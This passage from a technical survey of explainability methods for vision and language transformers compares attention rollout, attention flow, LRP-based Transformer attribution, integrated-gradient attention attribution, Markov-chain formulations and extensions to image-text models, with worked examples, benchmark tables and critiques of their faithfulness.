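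These figures omit constant factors and show how the amount of computation grows, not actual running times. The rollout figure is for computing only the CLS row. Multiplying the full matrices takes roughly 90 million steps in ViT-Base, which is still very little for a modern processor. At a billion steps per second, the 217 billion steps for flow would take more than three minutes per image, or about four months for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet.

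Image benchmarks usually leave flow out, probably because it requires so much computation. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on images, including rollout but not flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht note that optimisation problems like the one flow solves generally do not run in parallel, so graphics processors speed it up less than they do rollout. On text, though, they found that their own version of flow took roughly as long to run as other explanation methods.

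Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, suggest shrinking the graph by merging layers or neighbouring tokens. Merging patches in two-by-two blocks would reduce the 197 tokens of ViT-Base to 50 and the computation needed for attention flow by a factor of about 240, but the heatmap would have only 7 by 7 cells.

### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) also gave flow a theoretical defence in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. They connected it with the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that divides a payoff among players who earn it together. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time.

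Unlike a test that removes one token at a time, the Shapley value gives both dogs in the photograph of two dogs the same positive score, because whichever joins first raises the payoff. A player that never adds anything gets zero, and the values of all players add up to the full payoff. But an exact calculation has to consider every subset of players, which is impossible for 196 patches, so a method that produced Shapley values in a reasonable time would be valuable.

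Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define a game in which the players are the tokens of one layer and the payoff is the total flow through the network. They calculate one maximum flow for the whole network and keep it fixed, so blocking a token removes only that token's flow. Each token therefore adds the same amount to the payoff regardless of the order in which tokens are added, and this amount is its Shapley value.

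Metzger and colleagues object that tokens in the same layer compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. Recalculating the flow for each group of tokens in the small example shows the problem. Alone, p1 can receive 0.7 and p2 can receive 0.6, but together they can receive only 0.9. So p2 adds 0.6 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins after p1. The Shapley values of this game are (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), while the flow scores are (0.5, 0.7, 0.6). The Shapley values equal the rollout scores only because both upper weights in the example happen to be 0.5.

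Keeping a single flow fixed avoids this problem, but Azarkhalili and Libbrecht point out that a network can have many maximum flows. In the example, a total flow of 1 can reach the three tokens as (0.5, 0.5, 0) or as (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), so the score of p2 would depend on which solution the algorithm found. Abnar and Zuidema's own scores do not have this defect, because each token's score is the size of a separate maximum flow, which is always unique even if several routes achieve it.

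The rollout scores (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) are also a maximum flow in the example. This holds for any number of layers when the flow starts from the CLS token alone, because rollout never exceeds a capacity and its scores always add up to one, the maximum. If Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument worked for flow, it would also work for rollout, but they state that rollout scores cannot be Shapley values.

Both critical papers propose a fix. Metzger and colleagues calculate each token's flow separately and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that grows without limit as the flow through an edge approaches zero or full capacity, which leaves only one solution. They also define the payoff as a sum over the tokens.

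The repaired proofs are correct but give little information about the model. Any list of numbers consists of Shapley values for the game in which a group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers, and Metzger and colleagues themselves call the correspondence trivial. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that total flow does not measure whether a prediction is correct, but suggest that it reflects the model's confidence. It cannot reflect confidence in a classifier that uses only the CLS token, because the total flow from this token is 1 for every image. Removing a token that adds nothing to the total flow might also still change the prediction.

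### Rollout in vision transformers

Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout to draw the attention maps in their paper on the vision transformer. They averaged the 16 heads in each of the 24 layers of ViT-Large, multiplied the resulting matrices across all layers, and laid the result over photographs. Their short description does not mention the identity matrix. One figure shows representative examples and another shows a random selection. They concluded from these maps that the model attends to regions that matter for the class.

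"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" (October 2020) judged its rollout maps by eye, so its figures are evidence that rollout is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model's computation. Chefer and colleagues included rollout in their perturbation tests in December 2020.

Researchers still use rollout in 2026, often in the same way. *An interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (2026) lays rollout heatmaps over MRI scans. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), which uses an image-text model to warn a simulated vehicle of obstacles, interprets its rollout maps more cautiously. In its three example frames, the map moves towards a barrel as the barrel enters the vehicle's path, but the paper uses the maps only as a qualitative check and warns against taking them as faithful explanations.

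Other papers use rollout as a component of a method rather than to explain a model. *SteerSeg* (2026) uses it to locate the object that a text query describes in a video. For this purpose, the map only has to highlight the right object, whether or not it reflects the model's reasoning.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trains a vision transformer to produce rollout maps that resemble human attention. After such training, a human-like map is no longer independent evidence of how the model works.

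Comparisons of explanation methods also include rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) chose it because it stays close to the forward pass and needs no gradient, but notes that the map does not depend on the class. *DEX-AR* (2026) uses it as a baseline for models that generate text about images and criticises it for not capturing the direct influence of attention on the prediction.

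Attention rollout does not apply to every vision transformer. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, only one of the seven transformers had a CLS token with attention to all patches. The other six, including the widely used Swin, restrict or replace this kind of attention, so the researchers could not apply rollout to them.

On the remaining network, ViT-Base, they tested rollout with 1,000 images. It was the most stable of the 13 methods when they changed the image slightly, with a sensitivity of 0.090 against 0.186 for the next best. But its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box around the object in only 64 percent of images, compared with 61 percent for a random pixel and 93 percent for Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel. This result concerns plausibility, so it does not prove that rollout is unfaithful. But rollout's stability has little value by itself, since a map that never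 changed would be perfectly stable.

### What happens as layers accumulate

Multiplying many attention matrices can also make the rows of the product nearly equal, in which case the map for the CLS token is almost the same as the map for any other token. Each further layer replaces the rows with weighted averages of the previous rows, so it can't spread them further apart.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most dissimilar rows. It is 1 if these rows have no weight in common and 0 if all rows are equal. They prove that when the coefficient is small, every row of the rollout matrix is close to the average row.

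Their models predicted a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, each with its own token. The coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 layers and 0.0000015 with 20 layers. Rollout therefore lost nearly all information about which token was reading from which as depth increased, although the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed.

The common row carried some information, since its distance from equal weights was 0.13 to 0.16 in trained models and about 0.02 in untrained ones. Its ranking of the measurements often shared several of the top six with a gradient-based method's ranking, but the correlation between the two rankings across all 72 measurements was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues conclude that rollout describes how attention spreads through the layers but does not causally explain the prediction.

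The same effect could occur in vision transformers, though its size may differ. The models in this study were small, had no CLS token and processed tables instead of images. The researchers also averaged the rollout matrices over the test set before measuring them, which can make the rows look more alike than they are for a single input. A simple check for an image model would be to compare the rollout map of the CLS token with that of a background patch.

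### Choosing layers and weighting heads

Several later methods keep rollout's multiplication but change what is multiplied. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) uses attention to decide which image patches a device should send to a server for classification. This resembles a perturbation test, because the server's accuracy depends on whether the device sends the right patches. Ordinary rollout gave lower accuracy than last-layer attention unless the device sent only a small share of the patches.

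The paper attributes this to noise from the early layers, which rollout accumulates. Last-layer attention has a different weakness, because attention drifts towards the background in the final layers. Multiplying only a selected range of layers gave better results than either method. It also matched or exceeded a gradient-weighted method in the paper's main range of settings, and needed only one forward pass.

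Azarkhalili and Libbrecht changed the capacities in attention flow by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, setting negative products to zero, and averaging over the heads. The drop in probability after masking increased from 0.313 with plain attention weights to 0.498 on IMDB, and from 0.398 to 0.429 on Yelp. The gradient is computed from the model's output, so the map also depends on the prediction.

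*GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025), short for Gradient-Driven Multi-Head Attention Rollout, uses gradients to weight the heads in rollout. It calculates the gradient of the predicted class score with respect to the attention layers and measures the size of each head's part of that gradient, either as a sum of absolute values (L1) or as the root of a sum of squares (L2). It divides these sizes by their total to get the weights, multiplies each head's attention by its weight, and continues with a form of rollout.

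They tested it on a ViT-Large model fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for insertion. "Confidence rises" is the percentage of images for which the model was more confident when given only the explanation map than when given the full image.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Confidence rises |
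|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 10.09 | 10.75 | 65.8 |
| Rollout | 12.17 | 11.97 | 46.2 |
| GMAR, L1 | 10.62 | 12.15 | 56.1 |
| GMAR, L2 | 10.64 | 12.16 | 55.9 |

Weighting the heads improved rollout on all three measures, but the gain in insertion was below 0.2 points and Grad-CAM still scored better on the other two measures. Jo and colleagues do not report uncertainty or compare GMAR with the relevance methods of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. GMAR also uses only the size of each gradient, so a head that lowers the class score can receive as much weight as one that raises it.

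## Relevance propagation through a vision transformer, December 2020

Rollout and flow follow attention through the layers, but they return the same map for every class and use neither the value vectors nor the feed-forward blocks. In December 2020, Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed a method that uses LRP to pass relevance backwards from the score of a chosen class, giving every attention matrix relevance scores. It multiplies these scores by gradients, then combines the layers with a matrix product, as rollout does. Later papers call this method Transformer attribution.

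### How LRP divides a score

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed LRP for the image classifiers of the time. They wanted to split a classifier's output f(x) into one score per pixel, positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it. The output unit starts with a relevance of f(x), and conservation keeps the total the same in every layer:

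f(x) = sum of R over the last hidden layer = … = sum of R over the pixels

Many divisions satisfy this equation, and some are useless. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that divides a linear classifier's output among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. If two inputs contribute 5 and −3, the output is 2, and the rule gives them 1.25 and 0.75. The total is right, but the second input receives positive relevance even though it lowered the score.

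Their own rule keeps the sign by dividing relevance in proportion to the contributions themselves. If a unit j with activation aⱼ contributes aⱼwⱼₖ to each unit k in the layer above, where wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection, its relevance is:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) Rₖ

Suppose an output of 6 is the sum of two hidden units with values 4 and 2. Their relevances are then also 4 and 2. The first hidden unit got 3 from input x1 and 1 from x2. The second got 4 from x2 and −2 from x3. The relevances of x1, x2 and x3 are therefore 3, 1 + 4 = 5 and −2, which again add up to 6. The rule works poorly when the contributions to a unit almost cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero and the shares become very large.

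*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) supplied a theory for such rules. A Taylor decomposition approximates a function by its gradient at a reference point times the distance from that point. This is intractable for a whole deep network, so the paper uses one small decomposition per neuron instead. Chefer and colleagues write their general rule in this form. Each input receives relevance equal to its value, times the derivative of the layer's output with respect to that input, times the ratio of the output's relevance to the output. For a linear layer, this is Bach and colleagues' rule.

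A popular variant counts only positive activations and positive weights. This avoids the small denominators, but *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that it gives the heatmap nearly the same pattern whatever class the calculation starts from. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and a product of many such matrices approaches one whose columns all point in the same direction. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost identical.

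Sixt and colleagues studied convolutional networks, but the mathematics is close to that of rollout, whose rows also become alike as layers accumulate. They concluded that a method needs negative relevance to avoid this convergence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a different reading, in which such maps show the input information the network uses rather than scoring the inputs.

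### Three problems inside a transformer

The positive-only rule was designed for networks with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. A transformer's feed-forward blocks use GELU, which can produce negative values. A negative activation multiplied by a negative weight raises the next unit's input, but the positive-only rule leaves out this contribution.

Chefer and colleagues therefore keep every connection whose product of activation and weight is not negative. For example, activations of 2, −0.1 and 1 with weights of 1, −5 and −1 give products of 2, 0.5 and −1. The older rule assigns all the relevance to the first input, while the new rule assigns 80 percent to the first and 20 percent to the second. Neither rule assigns any to the third input, whose negative product lowered the sum.

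Residual connections cause a different problem, because they add two vectors that both depend on the image. If two corresponding entries are u = 100 and v = −99, their sum is 1. With a relevance of 1, the general rule gives u a share of 100/1 = 100 and v a share of −99/1 = −99. Conservation holds, since the shares add up to 1, but each share is about 100 times the original relevance in magnitude. ViT-Base has 24 residual additions, so this can happen many times in a single backward pass.

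Attention multiplies two matrices that both depend on the image, and this step does not conserve relevance. Take a head that gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 to values of 4 and 2. The output is 2 + 1 = 3, and suppose its relevance is also 3. The rule assigns relevance of 2 and 1 to the two weights, because those are their contributions to the output, and assigns the same amounts to the two values. Total relevance grows from 3 to 6. The paper's appendix proves that this doubling occurs for any matrix product.

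Chefer and colleagues treat both problems with one normalisation. Let Sᵤ and Sᵥ be the raw relevance totals of the two inputs, and S the total that arrives from above. Every entry of u is then rescaled as follows, and v in the same way:

new Rᵤ = Rᵤ × |Sᵤ| / (|Sᵤ| + |Sᵥ|) × S / Sᵤ

For the matrix product, the raw totals are equal, so each side gets half. The two weights in the example receive 1 and 0.5, the two values receive 1 and 0.5, and the total is 3 again. For the residual connection, the result is:

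| | u = 100 | v = −99 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shares | 100 | −99 | 1 |
| Normalised shares | 0.503 | 0.497 | 1 |

The shares are now moderate, but v has positive relevance even though it lowered the sum from 100 to 1. Bach and colleagues described this defect in 2015, when they divided a score by absolute size.

The guarantee also covers only each input's total, which must lie between zero and S, so single entries can still be very large. For example, if u = (100, −99) and v = (−99, 100), both entries of u + v are 1. If each of those entries has a relevance of 1, the raw totals of u and v are both 1, and the normalisation leaves the shares of 100 and −99 unchanged.

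### From relevance to a heatmap

The backward pass starts with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others. When it has passed through the whole network, every attention weight in every head has a relevance. An ordinary backward pass also gives every attention weight a gradient. For each block b, the method combines the two:

Ā(b) = I + average over heads of (∇A(b) ⊙ R(b))⁺

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative products to zero. The identity matrix I stands for the residual connection, as in rollout. The last step multiplies the blocks:

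C = Ā(1) Ā(2) … Ā(B)

The paper numbers the blocks from the output, so block 1 is the last one the image passes through and block B is the first. The product therefore runs in the same order as rollout's, from the top layer down, although the indices run the other way. The CLS row of C, without the CLS token's own score, becomes the heatmap.

In this invented example, a block has two heads, and the table shows the CLS token's row for two patches.

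| | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, relevance | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Head 1, gradient | 2 | −1 |
| Head 1, positive part of the product | 0.6 | 0 |
| Head 2, relevance | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Head 2, gradient | −1 | 0.5 |
| Head 2, positive part of the product | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average over heads | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The relevances add up to 0.8 and the final scores to 0.35. Doubling all the gradients would raise the total of the final scores to 0.7. Conservation holds for the LRP stage but not for the finished map, because the gradients, the clipping and the product over blocks all change the total. A patch's score ranks it against the other patches in the same image and does not measure its share of the class score. From 2022 onwards, researchers used proofs to examine conservation in transformers more strictly.

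The gradient corrects several faults of raw attention. The gradient of the class score with respect to Aᵢⱼ is the dot product of token j's value vector with the gradient at the head's output for token i. It therefore depends on the length and direction of the value vector, on the head and on the class. The gradient and the relevance both pass through the feed-forward blocks, so these blocks affect both, but the final product treats the blocks as if they left every token unchanged.

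The method only partly corrects the sign. Clipping removes evidence against the class, so a dark patch may be irrelevant or may have lowered the score. The rules for two-input operations can also produce negative relevance, which becomes positive when multiplied by a negative gradient, so the patch wrongly appears in the map as support for the class.

### Perturbation tests on ViT-Base

Chefer and colleagues ran the perturbation tests on ImageNet photographs to compare their method with five others: rollout, last-layer raw attention, Grad-CAM and two versions of LRP. Full LRP applies the positive-only rule all the way down to the pixels. Partial LRP, which follows Voita and colleagues, stops at the last attention matrix and displays that matrix's relevance. Chefer and colleagues left out attention flow because it was too slow.

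The table gives the areas under the accuracy curves. "Gap" is the negative area minus the positive area for the predicted class.

| Method | Positive, predicted class | Positive, true class | Negative, predicted class | Negative, true class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | – | 45.55 | – | 21.56 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | – | 53.10 | – | 33.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 33.56 | 41.52 | 42.02 | 7.46 |
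| Full LRP | 41.94 | 41.93 | 43.49 | 43.49 | 1.55 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 19.64 | 50.49 | 50.49 | 30.85 |
| Transformer attribution | 17.03 | 16.04 | 54.16 | 55.04 | 37.13 |

Transformer attribution did best on every measure, though it led rollout by 3.0 points on the positive test and only 1.1 on the negative. Full LRP had almost no gap between the two tests, so its ranking of the pixels was hardly better than a random order. The older rules seem to fail in a transformer, as the researchers had argued.

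The true-class columns test whether a method is class-specific. Both versions of LRP gave nearly the same areas for the predicted and true classes. Transformer attribution improved by about one point in each direction. One could expect only a small improvement, because ViT-Base classifies roughly four in five of these images correctly, and for those images the two maps are identical.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2021), who had a competing method, confirmed transformer attribution's advantage over rollout in *Explaining Information Flow Inside Vision Transformers Using Markov Chain*. They ran deletion and insertion tests on ViT-Base at two resolutions, on ViT-Large and on DeiT-Base, which has the same architecture as ViT-Base but was trained differently. Transformer attribution beat rollout on both tests in all four cases. Its lead on insertion was only 0.3 to 0.6 points on the three ViT models,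 but more than 10 points on DeiT-Base, because rollout did badly there. Rollout's deletion score on DeiT-Base was 26.39, worse than the 21.05 for raw attention.

### Segmentation, film reviews and two objects

The second set of experiments compared the heatmaps with human annotations. For images, Chefer and colleagues used 4,276 photographs from 445 ImageNet categories with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. They counted every pixel that scored above the map's mean as part of the object, then measured pixel accuracy, the share of pixels classified correctly. They also measured intersection over union, which divides the area that the map and the outline share by the total area they cover. Their third measure, average precision, uses the scores without a threshold.

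| Method | Pixel accuracy | Mean average precision | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| Full LRP | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Transformer attribution | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

Transformer attribution leads rollout by 6.5 points in intersection over union but only 1.3 in average precision, which suggests that the threshold matters. Yuan and colleagues repeated the test and matched the original average precision exactly for raw attention, rollout and Transformer attribution. But when they set the threshold at 30 percent of the map's maximum, Transformer attribution's intersection over union was 55.70, below rollout's 57.17.

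The shape of the maps probably explains the reversal. Yuan and colleagues also measured how much of a map's total score fell inside the box around the object, and the shares were similar, at 55.83 percent for Transformer attribution and 54.07 percent for rollout. But rollout spread its scores much more evenly over the box, while Transformer attribution concentrated them in a few places. A threshold tied to the maximum therefore removes most of the Transformer attribution map.

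For text, Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative and tested it on 200 reviews in which people had marked the passages that supported the rating. They took the 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens from each method and used the F1 score to measure their overlap with the marked passages. Transformer attribution had the highest score at every number of tokens.

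They also pointed out a flaw in this test. The annotators marked whole sentences, which often contain both positive and negative words. Partial LRP highlights both kinds because it does not distinguish the classes in practice, so it agrees more with the annotators. A class-specific method scores lower because it leaves out the words that support the other rating. In most of the example reviews, rollout put its weight mainly on the separator token. The way words are split into tokens also affects a map. In one example, BERT split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", which supported opposite ratings.

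The most direct demonstration used photographs of two objects from different classes. Transformer attribution and Grad-CAM produced a different map for each object, though Grad-CAM's maps were less complete and had more artefacts. The other methods produced nearly the same map for both objects. These are selected examples, so they show that Transformer attribution can separate two classes but not how often it does. Yuan and colleagues found the same behaviour in their own examples, including a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, though they thought that Transformer attribution covered only part of each animal.

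### Which ingredient does the work

Transformer attribution combines LRP, gradients and a product over all blocks. Chefer and colleagues removed some of these parts to see how much each adds.

| Variant | Mean intersection over union | Positive | Negative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 |
| Attention in place of its gradient | 59.88 | 18.23 | 52.88 | 34.65 |
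| Last block only | 59.93 | 18.01 | 52.43 | 34.42 |
| Second block from the input only | 39.06 | 27.33 | 37.42 | 10.09 |

The last block alone reached 59.93, while raw attention from the same block reached 46.37. Multiplying relevance by gradient in a single block therefore added 13.6 points, and taking the product over the other blocks added 2.0. Chefer and colleagues also concluded that most of the advantage comes from combining relevance with gradients. The other blocks still matter for the comparison with rollout, because the last-block variant scored below rollout's 53.10 on the negative test, as did the variant without gradients.

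The product may add little because of the scale of its factors. If each block's matrix is I + E, the product of two blocks is

(I + E₁)(I + E₂) = I + E₁ + E₂ + E₁E₂

The term E₁E₂ represents the paths that use attention in both blocks. In rollout, every row of E adds up to one, so these paths contribute a lot to the result, but in Transformer attribution the rows have no fixed total. If they add up to much less than one, E₁E₂ is close to zero and the heatmap is close to a plain sum of the CLS rows of all blocks. The method would then capture less of the mixing of tokens across layers than its formula suggests.

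The ablation does not test what LRP contributes, because no variant keeps the gradient and replaces the relevance with attention. It tests only the gradient's contribution, by replacing the gradient with attention. The missing comparison was the most important one, since the positive-contribution rule and the normalisation exist only to make LRP work in a transformer. In March 2021, the same researchers dropped LRP and multiplied attention by its gradient.

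### Whether an object's outline shows faithfulness

A segmentation test mainly measures plausibility, because it assumes that the network relies on the object. A method that finds prominent objects scores well even if the network relies on the background. Chefer and colleagues wrote that it is unclear whether a map should cover the whole object or only the few places that decide the prediction, and they aimed for good results on the accepted benchmarks.

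Two years later, a group with two of the same members presented evidence that the assumption is often wrong. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) found that ViT and DeiT models tend to give too much weight to the background. For example, a network classified a lemon on grass as a golf ball and a bus in snow as a snowplough.

They fine-tuned the networks on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes, so that the relevance map would lie on the object. One part of the training objective penalised relevance on the background, another rewarded relevance on the object, and a third kept the network confident in its original prediction. When they repeated the segmentation test with the same explanation method, mean intersection over union rose from 58.3 to 65.8 for ViT-Base and from 54.4 to 66.4 for ViT-Large.

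The networks had changed but the explanation methods had not, and the scores rose by more than the 6.5 points that separate Transformer attribution from rollout in the original test. A segmentation score therefore depends on which parts of the image the network uses as well as on the quality of the explanation. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf also report that without the third part of the objective, the maps came to resemble the outlines while accuracy collapsed.

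The accuracy figures support the claim about backgrounds independently of the heatmaps, which would be circular evidence on their own. After fine-tuning with hand-drawn outlines, ViT-Base's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 80.3% on ImageNet but rose from 35.1% to 42.2% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with controlled backgrounds and viewpoints. Across all the models, the average gain was 5.0 points on ObjectNet but only 0.9 on sketches, which usually have a plain background or none. One would expect this pattern if the networks had learned to rely less on the background. It is also indirect evidence that the relevance maps were at least partly faithful, since correcting them also corrected the networks' behaviour.

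The 2020 segmentation results agree fairly well with the perturbation tests. Both rank Transformer attribution first, raw attention fourth, Grad-CAM fifth and full LRP last, differing only on the order of rollout and partial LRP. ViT-Base seems to rely on the object in ordinary ImageNet photographs enough for the two kinds of test to broadly agree. But faithfulness has to be judged by the perturbation tests, where Transformer attribution has a smaller lead over rollout.

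### Attribution from zero attention

Eight months before Transformer attribution, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, had combined attention with gradients in BERT without using LRP. They treat the model's output F as a function of one layer's attention weights A and ask what happens as these weights grow from zero to their actual values. The attribution of head h is

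Attr(Aₕ) = Aₕ ⊙ (average of ∂F(αA)/∂Aₕ as α goes from 0 to 1)

This applies integrated gradients, an earlier attribution method for inputs, to attention weights. Averaging the gradient as the weight rises from zero matters where the output has levelled off. For example, if the score is S = 2a − a² and the weight is a = 1, the gradient is 2 − 2a = 0, so the product of weight and gradient is zero, even though the score rose from 0 to 1 as the weight did. The average gradient over that range is 1, so the attribution is 1, which equals the full rise in the score.

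The scores for all heads of a layer add up to the difference between the output with the actual attention and the output with no attention. Unlike the LRP version, this form of conservation holds for the finished scores, apart from a small error because Hao and colleagues approximate the average with 20 steps. But it applies to each layer separately, and the method does not trace the scores back to the input. It produces a table of connections between tokens for each layer rather than a single heatmap.

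In an example where BERT had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the separator token had large attention weights but little attribution. The connection between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second had the highest attribution. Hao and colleagues tested the scores by removing all but 10 percent of BERT's heads on MNLI, a dataset of such sentence pairs. Accuracy was about 60 percent when they kept the heads their method ranked highest, and about 40 percent when they ranked heads by attention times the ordinary gradient.

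They also extracted the word pairs with the highest attribution and inserted them into other texts. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence lowered BERT's accuracy on pairs where the first sentence implies the second from 82.87 to 0.80 percent. The attributions therefore passed a harder test than looking sensible, since they were used to find words that break the model. But the altered text was compared only with unaltered text, not with text containing other inserted words, so the result does not show how much of the drop depends on choosing words by attribution.

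### Attention as a Markov chain

Yuan and colleagues used a similar gradient for vision transformers. They describe attention as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. The entries in each row of an attention matrix are positive and add up to one, so they can serve as these probabilities. Their method, Transition Attention Maps, starts with the CLS token's row in the last block and works back towards the input.

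This is rollout described in new terms, except that the last block has no residual connection. It also adds a final step that multiplies each patch's score by an integrated gradient, and only this step depends on the class. To compute the integrated gradient, Yuan and colleagues take the gradient of the class score with respect to the last block's attention, average it over 20 images that brighten from black to the photograph, and set negative values to zero.

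The table shows their results for ViT-Base. They masked 0 to 90 percent of the pixels, while Chefer and colleagues masked 10 to 90 percent, so the perturbation areas are not comparable.

| Method | Positive | Negative | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 24.10 | 57.79 | 16.57 | 59.47 |
| Transformer attribution | 21.06 | 58.73 | 14.23 | 60.02 |
| Transition Attention Maps | 20.30 | 59.94 | 13.08 | 61.92 |
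| – with the ordinary gradient | 21.36 | 57.97 | 13.96 | 60.63 |
| – with the last block only | 22.37 | 56.30 | 15.91 | 57.92 |
| – without the four blocks nearest the input | 19.67 | 61.53 | 12.77 | 63.23 |

The version with the ordinary gradient is essentially rollout multiplied by a gradient from the last block. It contains no LRP, yet it does about as well as Transformer attribution, slightly worse on the two perturbation tests and slightly better on deletion and insertion. This supports the suspicion that LRP contributed little to the success of the 2020 method.

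Tracing attention through several blocks helped more here than in the ablation by Chefer and colleagues. Using only the last block reduced the gap between the negative and positive areas from 39.6 to 33.9, while leaving out the four blocks nearest the input increased it to 41.9. Yuan and colleagues chose to leave out four blocks based on these same tests, which probably inflates the result for ViT-Base. The setting also beat Transformer attribution on deletion and insertion for the three other models, where they had not tuned it.

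Researchers have continued to use the Markov-chain description. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, apply the same attention matrix repeatedly until the scores stop changing, then use the final scores to measure each token's overall importance. They use these chains to segment images and improve image generation, not to explain a classifier's decisions. Walker, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining ViTs Using Information Flow*, found that transition matrices alone are not expressive enough to explain a vision transformer's output.

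## Extending relevance maps to image-text and detection models, March 2021

Rollout and Transformer attribution multiply one attention matrix per layer, which works when the same tokens attend to one another throughout the network. Many models that answer questions about photographs instead keep words and image regions in separate sets, and each set attends to the other. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) proposed a method that also covers these models, called generic attention explainability (GAE) in later papers. GAE keeps separate relevance matrices for words and regions and, unlike Transformer attribution, does not use LRP.

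### Three ways to combine two sets of tokens

Chefer and colleagues tested GAE on one model from each of three designs.

VisualBERT joins the words of a question and the regions of an image into one sequence, with a separator token between them. A separate object detector finds the regions beforehand, typically 36 in models of this kind. Every layer applies self-attention to the whole sequence, so a word can attend to other words and to regions in the same step.

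LXMERT first applies self-attention to the words and the regions separately, then connects them in five layers. Each of these layers starts with co-attention, in which the words supply queries and the regions supply keys and values, while a second computation does the reverse. The layer then applies self-attention within each set again. The CLS token is the first token of the text.

DETR takes an image, with no text, and predicts a class and a bounding box for each object. Its encoder applies self-attention to a grid of image features. Its decoder starts from a set of query tokens, each of which can become one detected object. The queries exchange information through self-attention and receive information from the encoder's output through co-attention, but no information passes from the queries back to the encoder.

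In VisualBERT, each layer's attention matrix covers every pair of tokens, so the older methods apply without changes. In LXMERT, the last text self-attention matrix has columns only for words, so it gives no scores for the image. The last co-attention matrix has a column for each region, but it doesn't account for information that reached the CLS token by another route. For example, if the word "dog" attends to a region in the third of the five layers and the CLS token then attends to "dog", the region affects the answer, but the CLS row of the last co-attention matrix may give it almost no weight. By the last layer, each region's vector is also a mixture of several regions.

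The co-attention matrices of successive layers usually cannot be multiplied together because they are not square. For a question of 10 tokens and an image of 36 regions, each matrix is 10 by 36.

DETR raises the same difficulty. The decoder's self-attention relates queries only to other queries, and its co-attention relates queries to encoder outputs that already mix features from across the image.

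### What raw attention had revealed about these models

Ten months before GAE, Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Behind the Scene*, examined the attention weights and vectors of LXMERT and UNITER, which, like VisualBERT, processes text and image as one joint sequence. They first tested whether image and text vectors become harder to tell apart in higher layers. They sorted each layer's vectors into two clusters and scored how well these matched the true division into words and image regions, with 1 meaning a perfect match. On captioned photographs from the Flickr30k Entities dataset, UNITER's score fell from 0.36 in the lowest layer to 0.20 in the highest. In LXMERT's five connecting layers, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.75, then fell to 0.43 in the last. Cao and colleagues suggest that LXMERT's vectors stay more distinct because it has separate parameters for each modality.

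They also added up the attention that UNITER's CLS token gives to words and to image regions. Words received more, especially in the middle layers, and Cao and colleagues concluded that the model relies more on text when making a decision. This conclusion depends on treating raw attention as a measure of importance, since they did not remove words or regions to check it.

Results for individual heads are more useful for judging explanation methods. Cao and colleagues looked for heads in which at least one image region gives more than half its attention to words. One of UNITER's 144 heads met this condition in 92 percent of the samples, but only 15 percent of the heads met it in more than half of the samples. A plain average over heads therefore dilutes the contribution of the few that carry information from text to image.

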